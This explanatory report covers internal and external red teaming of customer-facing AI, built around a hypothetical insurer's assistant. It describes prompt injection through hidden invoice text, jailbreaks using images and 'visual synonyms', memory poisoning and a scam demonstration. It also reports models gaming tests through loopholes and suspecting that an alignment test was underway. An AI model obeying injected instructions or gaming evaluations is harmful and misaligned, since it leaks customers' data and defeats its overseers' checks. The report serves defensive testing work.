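# Internal teams and outside experts as continuing adversarial testers of customer-facing AI

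## What adversarial testers of AI products do

Adversarial testers of an AI product make authorised attempts to get it to fail, misbehave or cause harm, so that the company behind it can fix the faults. A group of these testers is called a red team. Some red teams are company staff and others are outside experts, and software now carries out some of the attacks. Testing may stop at launch or continue for as long as customers use the product.

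Insurance is a typical setting. The European Union's insurance authority (EIOPA, 2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, and 36% reported developing chatbots, voicebots or similar applications for customers, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Suppose one such assistant is nearly ready. A customer logs in and types questions, and the assistant can look up the customer's policy and claims, read documents the customer uploads, and forward documents to repairers, doctors or the customer's own email address.

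The insurer's staff run ordinary checks on the assistant. They ask common questions and compare the replies with the policy booklet, upload some sample invoices, and confirm that forwarded documents arrive. The assistant passes every check but still has three serious faults.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Suppose a dishonest garage sends a customer an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to send the full claims file to an outside address. When the customer uploads the invoice, the assistant sends the file. The sample invoices could not have exposed this weakness, because nobody had put instructions in them. Real products have had the same weakness. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found ways to extract company data, through public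 forms, from AI agents built on Microsoft and Salesforce platforms. Both companies issued patches.

Another customer, whose house has stood empty for seven weeks, asks about a burst pipe. The assistant quotes the burst-pipe clause word for word and adds that the insurer will pay, although the policy excludes houses left empty for more than thirty days. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, notes that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and apply it wrongly to one person. It can also fail to pass on a message that starts a legal process, such as a formal dispute. Comparing replies with the policy booklet catches neither error. Such mistakes can cost money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket, although no such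 rule existed. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

The remaining fault is in the chat window's software. With each new message, the customer's browser sends back the whole conversation, but the insurer's server checks only the latest part. Anyone with a little technical skill can rewrite an earlier message to add text that the filter would have stopped. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* describes much the same flaw, which outside testers found in Eurostar's customer chatbot. Eurostar says customer data was never at risk.

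### The model and the product around it

The insurer's assistant is a customer-facing AI system, an AI product that members of the public or a company's clients use directly. The system includes the model (the trained AI that produces the replies), the standing instructions the model receives, the customer records, the tools (here, the one that forwards documents) and the filters that screen messages. The insurer is the deployer, the company that offers customers a product built on a model. It probably did not train that model. EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on outside suppliers, and either buy finished products or build on models others have trained.

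A model can pass every safety test its maker runs and still end up in an unsafe product. Much model testing checks whether the model will produce dangerous or offensive text. A claims file contains nothing offensive, but forwarding it to the wrong person can do harm. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

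Tools also make a model's existing weaknesses more dangerous. Language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are supposed to process. A model that follows an instruction hidden in that material produces only odd text in a bare chat window, but it can leak medical details if it has a claims file and can send email. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model fed untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information it has been given.

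Some faults have nothing to do with the model. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports on a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform on which companies build customer-service bots. Someone who had compromised one chatbot could silently watch its conversations, impersonate it, and sometimes interfere with other bots in the same project. Testing only the model can miss flaws like this. It can also turn up attacks that work on the bare model but fail against the product because its filters block them.

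### Tiger teams and red teams

A tiger team is a group of specialists brought together to solve a particular problem or reach a particular goal. In security work the name means a group that tests an organisation's defences by trying to defeat them, and an internal red team does the same job. A 1964 aerospace conference paper used the term for specialists who hunted down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. By 1972 it had reached computer security: MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, cite a US Air Force panel's finding that tiger teams had beaten existing systems' controls whenever they tried. "Red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American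 Cold War simulations red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency took up red teams to test classified systems. (The same authors place "tiger team" in the 1990s, which is about twenty years too late.)

Computer red teams mostly tried to break into systems. Testers of AI products have a wider job, because these products can do harm even when nobody has broken in. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* describes the practice as covering both security and harmful or unfair output. It gives the example of the new Bing search engine, whose testers looked at what ordinary users might run into as well as what attackers might do. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team has played distressed users to see how chatbots respond. The team has also asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times per prompt,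 and counted the genders by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it.

Not everyone has accepted the wider meaning of red teaming. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* still describes it as a simulated attack that assesses security. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues call the practice fuzzy in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project to write guidance on red teaming, including definitions.

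### How it differs from other checks

An adversarial tester starts with a result that must never occur, such as a stranger receiving a claims file, and looks for any way to cause it. This differs from quality assurance, in which the insurer's staff check whether the product does what its makers intended. They write test cases, each with an input and an expected result, and count how many pass.

The most similar practice is penetration testing, an authorised attack on a computer system. At the insurer, a penetration tester would try to log in as another customer or reach the claims database from outside. A good tester might well find the flaw in the chat window, but the burst-pipe answer would normally fall outside the assignment because it involves no intrusion.

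A benchmark is a public set of tasks with a scoring method. The insurer might sensibly use one to choose between two suppliers' models by comparing them on the same thousand harmful requests. But no public dataset covers this insurer's exclusions or its forwarding tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined, whereas red teaming takes more human effort but can find new ones. Those discoveries can later be turned into benchmarks.

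An audit compares a system with a set of requirements. An auditor might ask whether the insurer has a policy on AI (49% of insurers in EIOPA's survey had one), whether it keeps logs, and who approved the launch. The auditor may read the red team's results closely without attacking the system.

These checks overlap, and companies often buy several of them from one supplier. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to question whether a job needs AI at all when someone first proposes the product, not just attack the finished product. That is closer to the military tradition, in which red teams challenged plans as well as defences. Most of what AI companies call red teaming starts later, once there is a system to attack.

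### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a hypothesis. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) lists questions for testers to settle beforehand, including what they are testing, which safeguards it already has, what sort of attacker they assume, which weakness they are looking for, and what will count as success. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards. For the insurer, the hypothesis might be that a person with no account can obtain a customer's claims file by hiding an instruction in an invoice.

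The tester creates the invoice and uploads it to a test copy of the assistant set up with fictitious customers. The tester repeats the upload many times because a generative model can respond differently to the same input. If the file goes out in 6 of 40 attempts, the attack success rate is 15% of attempts. A tester could instead try ten disguises for the instruction and count each as one scenario. If four worked at least once, the rate would be 40% of scenarios. Both figures describe the same assistant, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states whether it counts attempts or scenarios.

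Repeating an attack matters even more when it fails. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail on all of twenty attempts about 36% of the time. A tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Next comes the record. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a standard set of headings, and the insurer's case fits them easily.

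| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Test copy of the assistant, with its instructions, filters and forwarding tool |
| Actor | Dishonest garage with no access to the insurer's systems |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Prompt injection through an uploaded document; the invoice itself, the steps, 40 attempts |
| Weakness | The model follows text inside documents; the tool accepts any address |
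| Impact | Medical and bank details reach a stranger |

The severity rating combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The rating here is high because the attacker needs only a PDF and a willing recipient, and the loss is grave. The insurer's rules, set in advance, may make this a launch-blocking finding, which the company must fix or formally accept before release. Other cases are harder to rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain, but that testers may not know how often a prompt will produce harmful content, or why, and may disagree about whether the content is harmful. The insurer would want a claims handler's opinion on the burst-pipe answer.

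The red team usually leaves repairs to others. At Microsoft, the testers identify risks and the product teams design the fixes. The insurer's engineers could strip invisible text from uploads, which would stop this invoice but perhaps not one with the instruction inside a photograph. They could also restrict the forwarding tool to addresses the insurer has already verified. This second repair is stronger because it keeps the file from reaching the garage even when the model follows the hidden instruction, but doing both is better still. When Microsoft's testers found that an outdated component exposed a video-processing product to attack, the product's engineers updated the component and also cut it off from the network.

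Finally, the tester checks the repair by repeating the original attack and trying variations on it. The tester also makes sure that honest customers can still send documents to their doctors, since a repair can break something else. Majumdar and colleagues argue that without this loop of tracking, fixing and checking, red teaming is only a performance. The insurer then keeps the invoice as a regression test and runs it again after every change, however small. Microsoft warns that rewording a product's standing instructions alters the model's responses in ways that developers can discover only by testing.

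### Three separate choices

A company can make three decisions about red teaming separately, though arguments about red teams often conflate them. The first is whether to use internal testers, who are its own employees, or external testers, who work elsewhere, for instance at a university, a specialist firm or a public body. The second is how much of the attacking to automate. The third is whether to test in a campaign, which has a fixed scope, team and period, or as continuing work.

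The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Defense Department, treated a team's membership and duration as separate choices. Members could come from inside or outside the organisation, and the team could be short-lived or standing. Our insurer could borrow six of its own engineers for a fortnight before launch, or keep an outside firm on contract all year. It could also offer a bug bounty, a standing promise to pay anyone who reports a qualifying fault, which is both external and continuous. Outside testers are not necessarily independent, meaning free to choose tests and report results without losing pay, access or position. A firm that hopes for next year's contract might lose it by reporting unwelcome results.

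Testers can automate part of their work. With PyRIT, which Microsoft built for its testers, a person sets the goal and the program generates variations, sends them and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find automatic scoring good enough for spotting hate speech but less reliable in fields such as medicine, where they call in specialists. The insurer could have software try ten thousand disguised invoices overnight, but might still need a person to decide whether the burst-pipe answer was wrong.

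People hold four competing views on how to arrange this work. Supporters of a permanent internal team argue that people who know the product and stay with it find faults early and can press colleagues to fix them. Supporters of outside experts reply that employees share their company's blind spots and its interest in launching, and that no single employer has all the knowledge the job requires. Supporters of automated attackers would have AI make most of the attempts, because people cannot make enough of them, and have human testers choose targets and judge results. Sceptics argue that a list of faults, whoever found them, proves little about the faults that remain.

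## The case for a permanent internal team

Supporters of a permanent internal team think it has several advantages over outside experts. Testers on the insurer's own staff could read the forwarding tool's code and see that it accepts any address. They could attack an early version of the assistant months before launch, while the design is still easy to change, and they could work with confidential material without a new contract. If engineers changed the assistant, the testers could attack the new version the next day. They would also still remember attacks from a year earlier, such as the invoice with the white text.

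Microsoft's AI Red Team has published a good deal about its work, so readers can check these claims against one team's record.

### How Microsoft's team began and changed

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar says in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that he founded the team in 2018, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates its launch to 2019. The team began as a security group that looked for ways hostile states and other well-equipped attackers could steal data from machine-learning systems, corrupt their results or disable them.

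Then Microsoft got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Siva Kumar recalls that the team's tools, procedures and catalogue of known failures suddenly did not work. Attacks on earlier systems had, for example, fooled image-recognition software into labelling a panda as a gibbon. An attacker no longer needed much technical skill, because a chatbot could go wrong in reply to an ordinary sentence. The team added to its list of opponents a character Siva Kumar described to CSO Online as "a teenager with a potty mouth".

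Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative AI could do harm even without an attacker. Ray reports in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024) that the two groups merged, and that the combined team now looks for security faults and social harms together. It remains separate from Microsoft's conventional security red team, but the two teams work more closely now that AI agents combine both kinds of risk.

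The AI Red Team also sits outside the teams that build products. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, one of the red team's directors, compares it to a car's indicator light, which signals a fault, and the product's engineers to the mechanics who fix it. Other staff measure how serious each fault is.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the AI Red Team manually tests models and products designated high risk. The developers of other products generally test their own, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch. Siva Kumar's rule of thumb is that his team has probably tested any Copilot an executive has talked about on stage.

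The best-known products are not always the riskiest, however. A little-known assistant that can email medical records may be more dangerous than a famous chatbot that can only talk. The risk label also depends partly on the people whose work is being reviewed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a system that sorts products by employees' answers to a few factual questions, with quality checks on the results. Despite these checks, a team that misunderstood its product might avoid closer review.

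Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, did get that scrutiny. The AI Red Team helped reviewers identify its main risks, including prompt injection, but the team developing Cowork ran the custom evaluations. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft reports that Cowork was more resistant to attack but gives no figures.

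### Lessons from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues' January 2025 paper draws on more than 80 Microsoft campaigns covering over 100 products. One of its eight lessons is that simple attacks are usually enough. Academic researchers often use a model's internal numbers to calculate a string of characters that will push it towards a forbidden answer, but real attackers seldom do. Siva Kumar's team searched forums such as Reddit, 4chan and Discord and found none of these strings, but it did find plenty of plain-language jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

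In one of the paper's case studies, a model that accepted both text and images refused direct requests for dangerous information, but gave harmful answers when testers wrote the instructions onto a picture. In another, the team instructed a language model on how to persuade a victim, then connected it to software that recognises and produces speech, creating a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam. The testers wanted to know how much the model could help a criminal, and they could not have learned this from a list of software faults because nothing had malfunctioned.

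Siva Kumar adds that, in his team's experience, larger models have been easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions more readily. An insurer that switched to a larger model for better answers might therefore make its assistant easier to attack.

The last of the eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues want companies to repeat rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than the attacker would gain. This is a good argument for continuous testing, but a company could hire outsiders to do it. The paper shows that a permanent internal team can find serious faults. Because it is the team's own account of selected cases, and no second team tested the same products, it doesn't show that outsiders would have missed those faults.

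The team has become busier since then. The technology news site DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft counts more than 100 in 2025. Agents account for much of the new risk, and they featured in over 30% of Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026. Testers have also started working on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

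### Do insiders have the advantages claimed for them?

Knowing the design helps testers choose targets. Westerhoff's team, for example, tailors each test to what the product can reach. But people who know a design well may have stopped questioning it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says the most expensive safety failures almost always come from design mistakes that nobody challenged early enough, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong.

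A separate red team is one answer to this problem, but central testers starting on their ninetieth product may know little about it, even if they know the company very well. The people who built the product know its design best, but they also have the most reason to think it sound.

Early access is an advantage when insiders get it. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* recounts that in October 2022 Microsoft assembled more than 20 specialists from across the company to probe GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's own safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds while engineers were still developing the product. They found risks that tests of the bare model had not revealed.

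But early access matters whoever employs the testers, and being on staff does not guarantee it. Microsoft concedes that by the time a red team finds a problem, engineers have often built most of the system. Outsiders can start early. In August 2022, two months before Microsoft assembled its own specialists, OpenAI began recruiting external experts to test GPT-4. It gave 41 of them early versions of the model.

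Bing Chat is also an awkward example for supporters of internal testing. Microsoft says that dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing it before release, but it still produced abusive replies after launch, and Microsoft had to restrict how much people could chat with it. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red-teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* found it an odd product to use as an example of extensive testing. The failure counts against the testers only if they missed the problem, and we cannot tell from the replies alone whether they did or whether Microsoft launched despite their warnings.

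Confidentiality is a weaker argument for an internal team than it sounds, because companies can bind outsiders by contract and limit what they see. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested its model through a custom secure interface. Our insurer could give an outside firm the test copy with fictitious customers. Employees have a clearer advantage when a test needs live customer records or unreleased code. Even then, secrecy can stop lessons from spreading. An attack on one product will often work on another with small changes, but Microsoft finds that such lessons tend to stay in the report on a single test.

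A standing team should be faster than outside experts because it can start work without negotiating a contract, but its size limits how much it can test. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 25 for every operation its red team carried out in 2025. The periods differ and one operation may cover several products, but the red team cannot attack most of what the company releases.

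Memory is one of the claimed advantages of a permanent team, but experience is most valuable when the next product resembles the last one. Siva Kumar's team at Microsoft had spent four years building an intuition for how AI systems fail, and GPT-4 made much of it useless.

Microsoft's RAMPART, a free testing framework released in May 2026, gives companies another way to keep a record of what testers find. Engineers use it to turn a red team's finding into a regression test, which they can still run after the person who found the fault resigns. That weakens the case for keeping the same testers, but the test still needs a sensible pass mark. RAMPART lets engineers require, for example, safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. The insurer's assistant leaked the claims file in 6 of 40 attempts, so it would pass with 85%. An experienced tester would know that 80% is far too low for medical records.

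### Central teams, product teams and borrowed staff

A central team pools scarce skills and can carry what it learns from one product to the next. Its members also don't report to the manager whose launch they might delay. Google describes two such teams in a filing published by the OECD. Its AI Red Team imitates real attackers, using the company's intelligence on current threats, and its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before launch. The second team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, images, audio, video and agents, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). This count can't be compared directly with Microsoft's, because an exercise at one company may be much smaller than an operation at the other.

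Google divides the work between teams, which lets each one specialise. But Microsoft's merged team is better placed to notice a fault that is both a security problem and a social harm, such as when a customer in distress receives someone else's medical history.

Testers inside a product team can immediately act on what they find. When Microsoft developed its image generator MAI-Image-1, the product's own staff tested the bare model, switched on the safety filters and tested it again. They found that the model might add children to a scene when nobody had asked for any, such as a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. But staff who test their own product also judge how serious the remaining problems are. The MAI-Image-1 team described its remaining problem images as mostly mild or ambiguous, and Microsoft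 does not say how many there were. The company also ran central evaluations of the next version before offering it to other developers.

The third option is to borrow employees from other jobs, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat. Salesforce, which sells business software, did this on a larger scale. *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes how more than 100 Salesforce employees attacked a chat version of the company's xGen model over several weeks, some in Palo Alto and others online. The organisers recruited volunteers through internal channels for AI enthusiasts, product testers and security experts, and suggested targets such as getting the model to reveal customer data, disparage Salesforce, contradict itself, or comply in another language with requests it refused in English.

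Participants in earlier exercises had complained about copying prompts into spreadsheets, so the organisers built a chat page that recorded everything automatically. Testers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, clear the conversation and remain anonymous. Most of the unconventional attacks came from anonymous testers. The organisers also ran a live leaderboard and gave prizes for the most successful and the most interesting attacks.

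The exercise produced thousands of prompts, which Salesforce used in safety training for several xGen models and to improve its prompt injection detector. Salesforce does not publish an overall attack success rate. Such a figure could be inflated, because testers judged their own attacks while competing for a prize for the most successes. Staff and software later reviewed the prompts and responses, which should have caught some of the exaggeration.

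The prize winners hint at what borrowed staff can add. All four prizes for the number of successful attacks went to people in AI or security jobs, while two of the three for interesting attacks went to a policy manager and a communications lead. This fits the idea that specialists find more faults and other people find different ones, though seven prizes are far too few to prove it.

Salesforce's main lesson was that a company needs to sort the results quickly and pass them to the model's developers before the developers move on to a newer version. Borrowed employees return to their jobs after the exercise, so someone permanent has to handle the results. The exercise also tested a model without the full product around it, and Salesforce planned to test combined systems and agents next. By September 2024, it had carried out 19 internal exercises and 2 external ones. It credits testing before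 launch with a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe output from one marketing feature.

Our insurer might sensibly keep one or two permanent testers to maintain the stored tests, and borrow claims handlers for a week before each major release. The handlers would immediately spot the wrong burst-pipe answer, but would probably never think of rewriting an earlier message in the browser.

### Skills, team sizes and costs

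These examples suggest the mix of skills a team needs. Security engineers find weaknesses such as the one in the chat window, and machine-learning specialists understand why a model follows instructions in an invoice. Other members need to know the customers' languages and the product's subject matter. Microsoft's testers speak 17 languages, including Mongolian and Telugu, and 95% speak more than one. The team has included a psychologist, a linguist, a neuroscientist and a specialist in bioweapons. Siva Kumar also mentions military veterans and people who have been in prison.

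Even so, a permanent team cannot employ an expert in everything. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate Copilot Health, Microsoft's assistant for medical questions. Microsoft accepts in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, which announces an External Red Team Alliance, that no single internal team can fully supply the expertise needed for the highest-risk failures.

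Published staff numbers are only a rough guide to what such a team requires. The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) reports that the team reached 400 people in 2023 and that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time. That count covers everyone responsible for making AI products safe, including people who write policies and build filters, so the red team must be smaller.

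Prices for outside testing help show when a permanent team makes financial sense. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* estimates that a single assessment costs between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for a test of the whole system. An insurer with one AI assistant could buy a thorough test every year for perhaps the cost of one or two specialists. Salesforce reviewed more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities in its 2026 financial year. At Forrester's prices, testing each of them once would cost between $6 million and $48 million, not including retests after repairs. A company on that scale has a strong reason to employ its own testers.

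### The strain on testers

Testers who try to make a model produce abuse, violence or sexual material have to look at what it produces. For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft's staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand, with child safety among their main concerns. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They recommend letting testers step away when they need to and giving them mental-health support. Permanent staff face this exposure for years, while employees borrowed for a few weeks may have had no preparation for it.

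Salesforce offers employees who encounter harmful content free access to licensed therapists, and its advocacy programme for women and several minority groups offers confidential conversations. It doesn't report how many testers used either service or whether they felt better afterwards. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues want researchers to study the psychological effects of red teaming and to learn from the experience of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. For now, counselling and the freedom to stop are reasonable precautions, but the companies' accounts contain no evidence of how well these measures protect testers.

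Reducing testers' exposure to distressing output seems more promising. Software can score the most obvious cases, and a stored test can run a hundred times without anyone rereading the output. But Siva Kumar argues that only a person can tell whether a response makes them uncomfortable, so some of the distress comes from the judgement that companies employ human testers to make.

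## The case for outside experts

The insurer may have good security engineers but nobody who knows how dishonest garages forge invoices. Supporters of outside testing would suggest hiring a fraud investigator for two weeks to fill that gap.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has brought in outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organised this work up to November 2024. OpenAI has changed some of its practices since then, but Microsoft and Salesforce have given similar reasons for using outsiders.

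### What OpenAI wanted from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues list four purposes of outside testing, one of which is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A fraudster could exploit that ability. OpenAI used the findings to develop safeguards and to check automatically that the model kept to its preset voices.

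Another purpose is to test safeguards. Testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Outsiders also supply subject knowledge. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments and how the models dealt with laboratory safety. Few software engineers could tell whether a plausible-looking protocol would work.

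The last reason to use outside experts is independent assessment. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outsiders make results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest, but they give no example. The outsiders' independence depends largely on their contracts.

The biology example is the most persuasive of these, because the work needed knowledge that most technology companies lack. The voice example is weaker, because anyone who talked to GPT-4o for long enough, including an OpenAI employee, might have heard the imitation. Ahmad and colleagues don't compare what outsiders and OpenAI's own staff found in the same model, so their examples show that outsiders are useful but not that they were necessary. Ahmad and colleagues also see a role for internal testers early in the process, and wherever legal problems or trade secrets make outside testing impractical.

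### How a campaign is built

OpenAI's staff decide which testers they need by first asking who might cause what harm, and to whom. For GPT-4, they prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. They also consider testers' languages, locations, ages and education.

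Staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have already seen early results. Outside experts can then widen or narrow the list. This is efficient, but it can carry the company's blind spots into the outside test. If the insurer asks a security firm to attack the upload feature, nobody may ask about the burst pipe. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving testers open-ended instructions when it wants to find new risks, and detailed instructions only for known ones.

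The instructions may describe what the system can do, which safeguards it has and how to record results. Testers' choice of attacks also depends partly on how they access the system. With a programming interface, they can send thousands of prompts automatically. The ordinary product shows them what customers will see, while a specialised testing page can display several replies side by side and include questions about each one. In the last phase of GPT-4o's testing, OpenAI had people talk to the model in real time through its iPhone app.

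Each tester records the prompts and replies, the type of problem, and how serious it seems, often with a note explaining the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the reply and, if so, whether the reply breaks it. When no policy applies, they may write one or change how the model should behave. Testers and OpenAI sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, and OpenAI makes the final decision.

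OpenAI has turned some outside testers' findings into automated tests and further research. Testers found that DALL-E 3 could produce sexual images, self-harm images and images suited to misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, so OpenAI used another GPT-4 program to check that this model either refused each bad prompt or made it safe by rewriting it. In a different campaign, testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and staff then studied whether one model could disguise a message for another to read.

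### Which version the testers see

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access. The earliest gives testers an unreleased model without safeguards. Testing it can reveal dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of how to grow a virus, early enough to influence the model's training. But a raw model is awkward to use and often gives worse answers than the finished one, so testers may underestimate it. They also learn little about what customers will encounter.

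At the next level, the unreleased model has some safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. Testers can try to get around those refusals and examine abilities the model gained from later training. They can't assess the product, because its filters and other outer defences are missing.

An unreleased version with those outer defences comes much closer. An outside tester could upload the white-text invoice to the insurer's test copy and see whether the claims file was sent outside the company. But the test copy may lack the monitoring that protects the live product. An attacker who succeeds on the fortieth attempt in a test might have had their account blocked by the tenth attempt on the live product.

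Only the released product has all its parts, including its links to outside tools and the staff who suspend suspicious accounts. By then, customers are exposed to any flaws the testers find.

An insurer that buys its model from a supplier can probably offer outsiders only the last two levels. It would have to rely on the supplier for evidence about the bare model.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from three other kinds of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which outside organisations apply their own methods. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had such organisations test the model's ability to hack, deceive people, plan laboratory work and operate for long periods without help. Those testing hacking and biology received versions with and without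 safeguards.

A tester who sees only an early version of a model cannot know which faults remain in the final one. In a survey answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

Some outsiders can now read a model's reasoning, the working notes it produces before it replies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes why this helped Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. Someone who saw only the answers would have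 been too confident in the result.

In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiment. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious person could make it, which took computing resources that few outsiders have. External assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they still depend on the company's data.

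In the third kind of assessment, specialists give their judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. This model is unguarded but easy to use, which avoids the main drawback of a raw model. The experts scored how much its guidance would help a novice and someone like themselves.

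OpenAI also continues to use external red teaming. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes internal and external attacks on the model's safeguards, plus repeat tests of every jailbreak found earlier.

The clearest change since 2024 is in what OpenAI expects an outside report to contain. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing and how much effort they put into the test. An outside test done with too little effort can be falsely reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a model's performance in a simulated hacking exercise rose by up to 59% when it could process 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, instead of 10 million, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.

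An outside test can also be too alarming. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After its reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Choosing among outside testers

According to OpenAI (2025), its network of red teamers in February 2025 included individual specialists, research institutions and civil society groups. Companies can also hire specialist firms, sponsor public contests or work with government institutes. The table's comparison is rough because prices and timetables vary widely.

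| Tester | Expertise | Access | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | Deep knowledge of one subject, language or region | Whatever the company grants, often through a special testing page | Fees, plus staff time to recruit and guide them | Quick once recruited |
| University groups | New attack methods and unsolved research questions | Often the public product, unless a partnership allows more | Grants, gifts or research contracts | Usually slow, because research sets the timetable |
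| Specialist firms | Experienced attackers with their own tools | Can include unreleased or unguarded versions under contract | $25,000 to $200,000 per assessment, on Forrester's estimate | Quick if a contract is in place |
| Public contests | A wide mix of people, some with unexpected talents | Usually versions with safeguards | Prizes of $171,800 and $300,000 in two large contests, plus organisation | Many attacks in a few weeks, after long preparation |
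| Government institutes | National security, including weapons and serious hacking | Can include unreleased models without safeguards | Largely public money, plus the company's time | Depends on the institute's priorities |

Specialist firms can run the same demanding tests on one model after another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is valuable to OpenAI, but it measures what a criminal could do with the model, not whether an insurer's own assistant leaks claims files.

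Governments have knowledge that companies can't easily buy. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on the grounds that they and the agencies they work with have unique national security expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI have also agreed to government tests before release.

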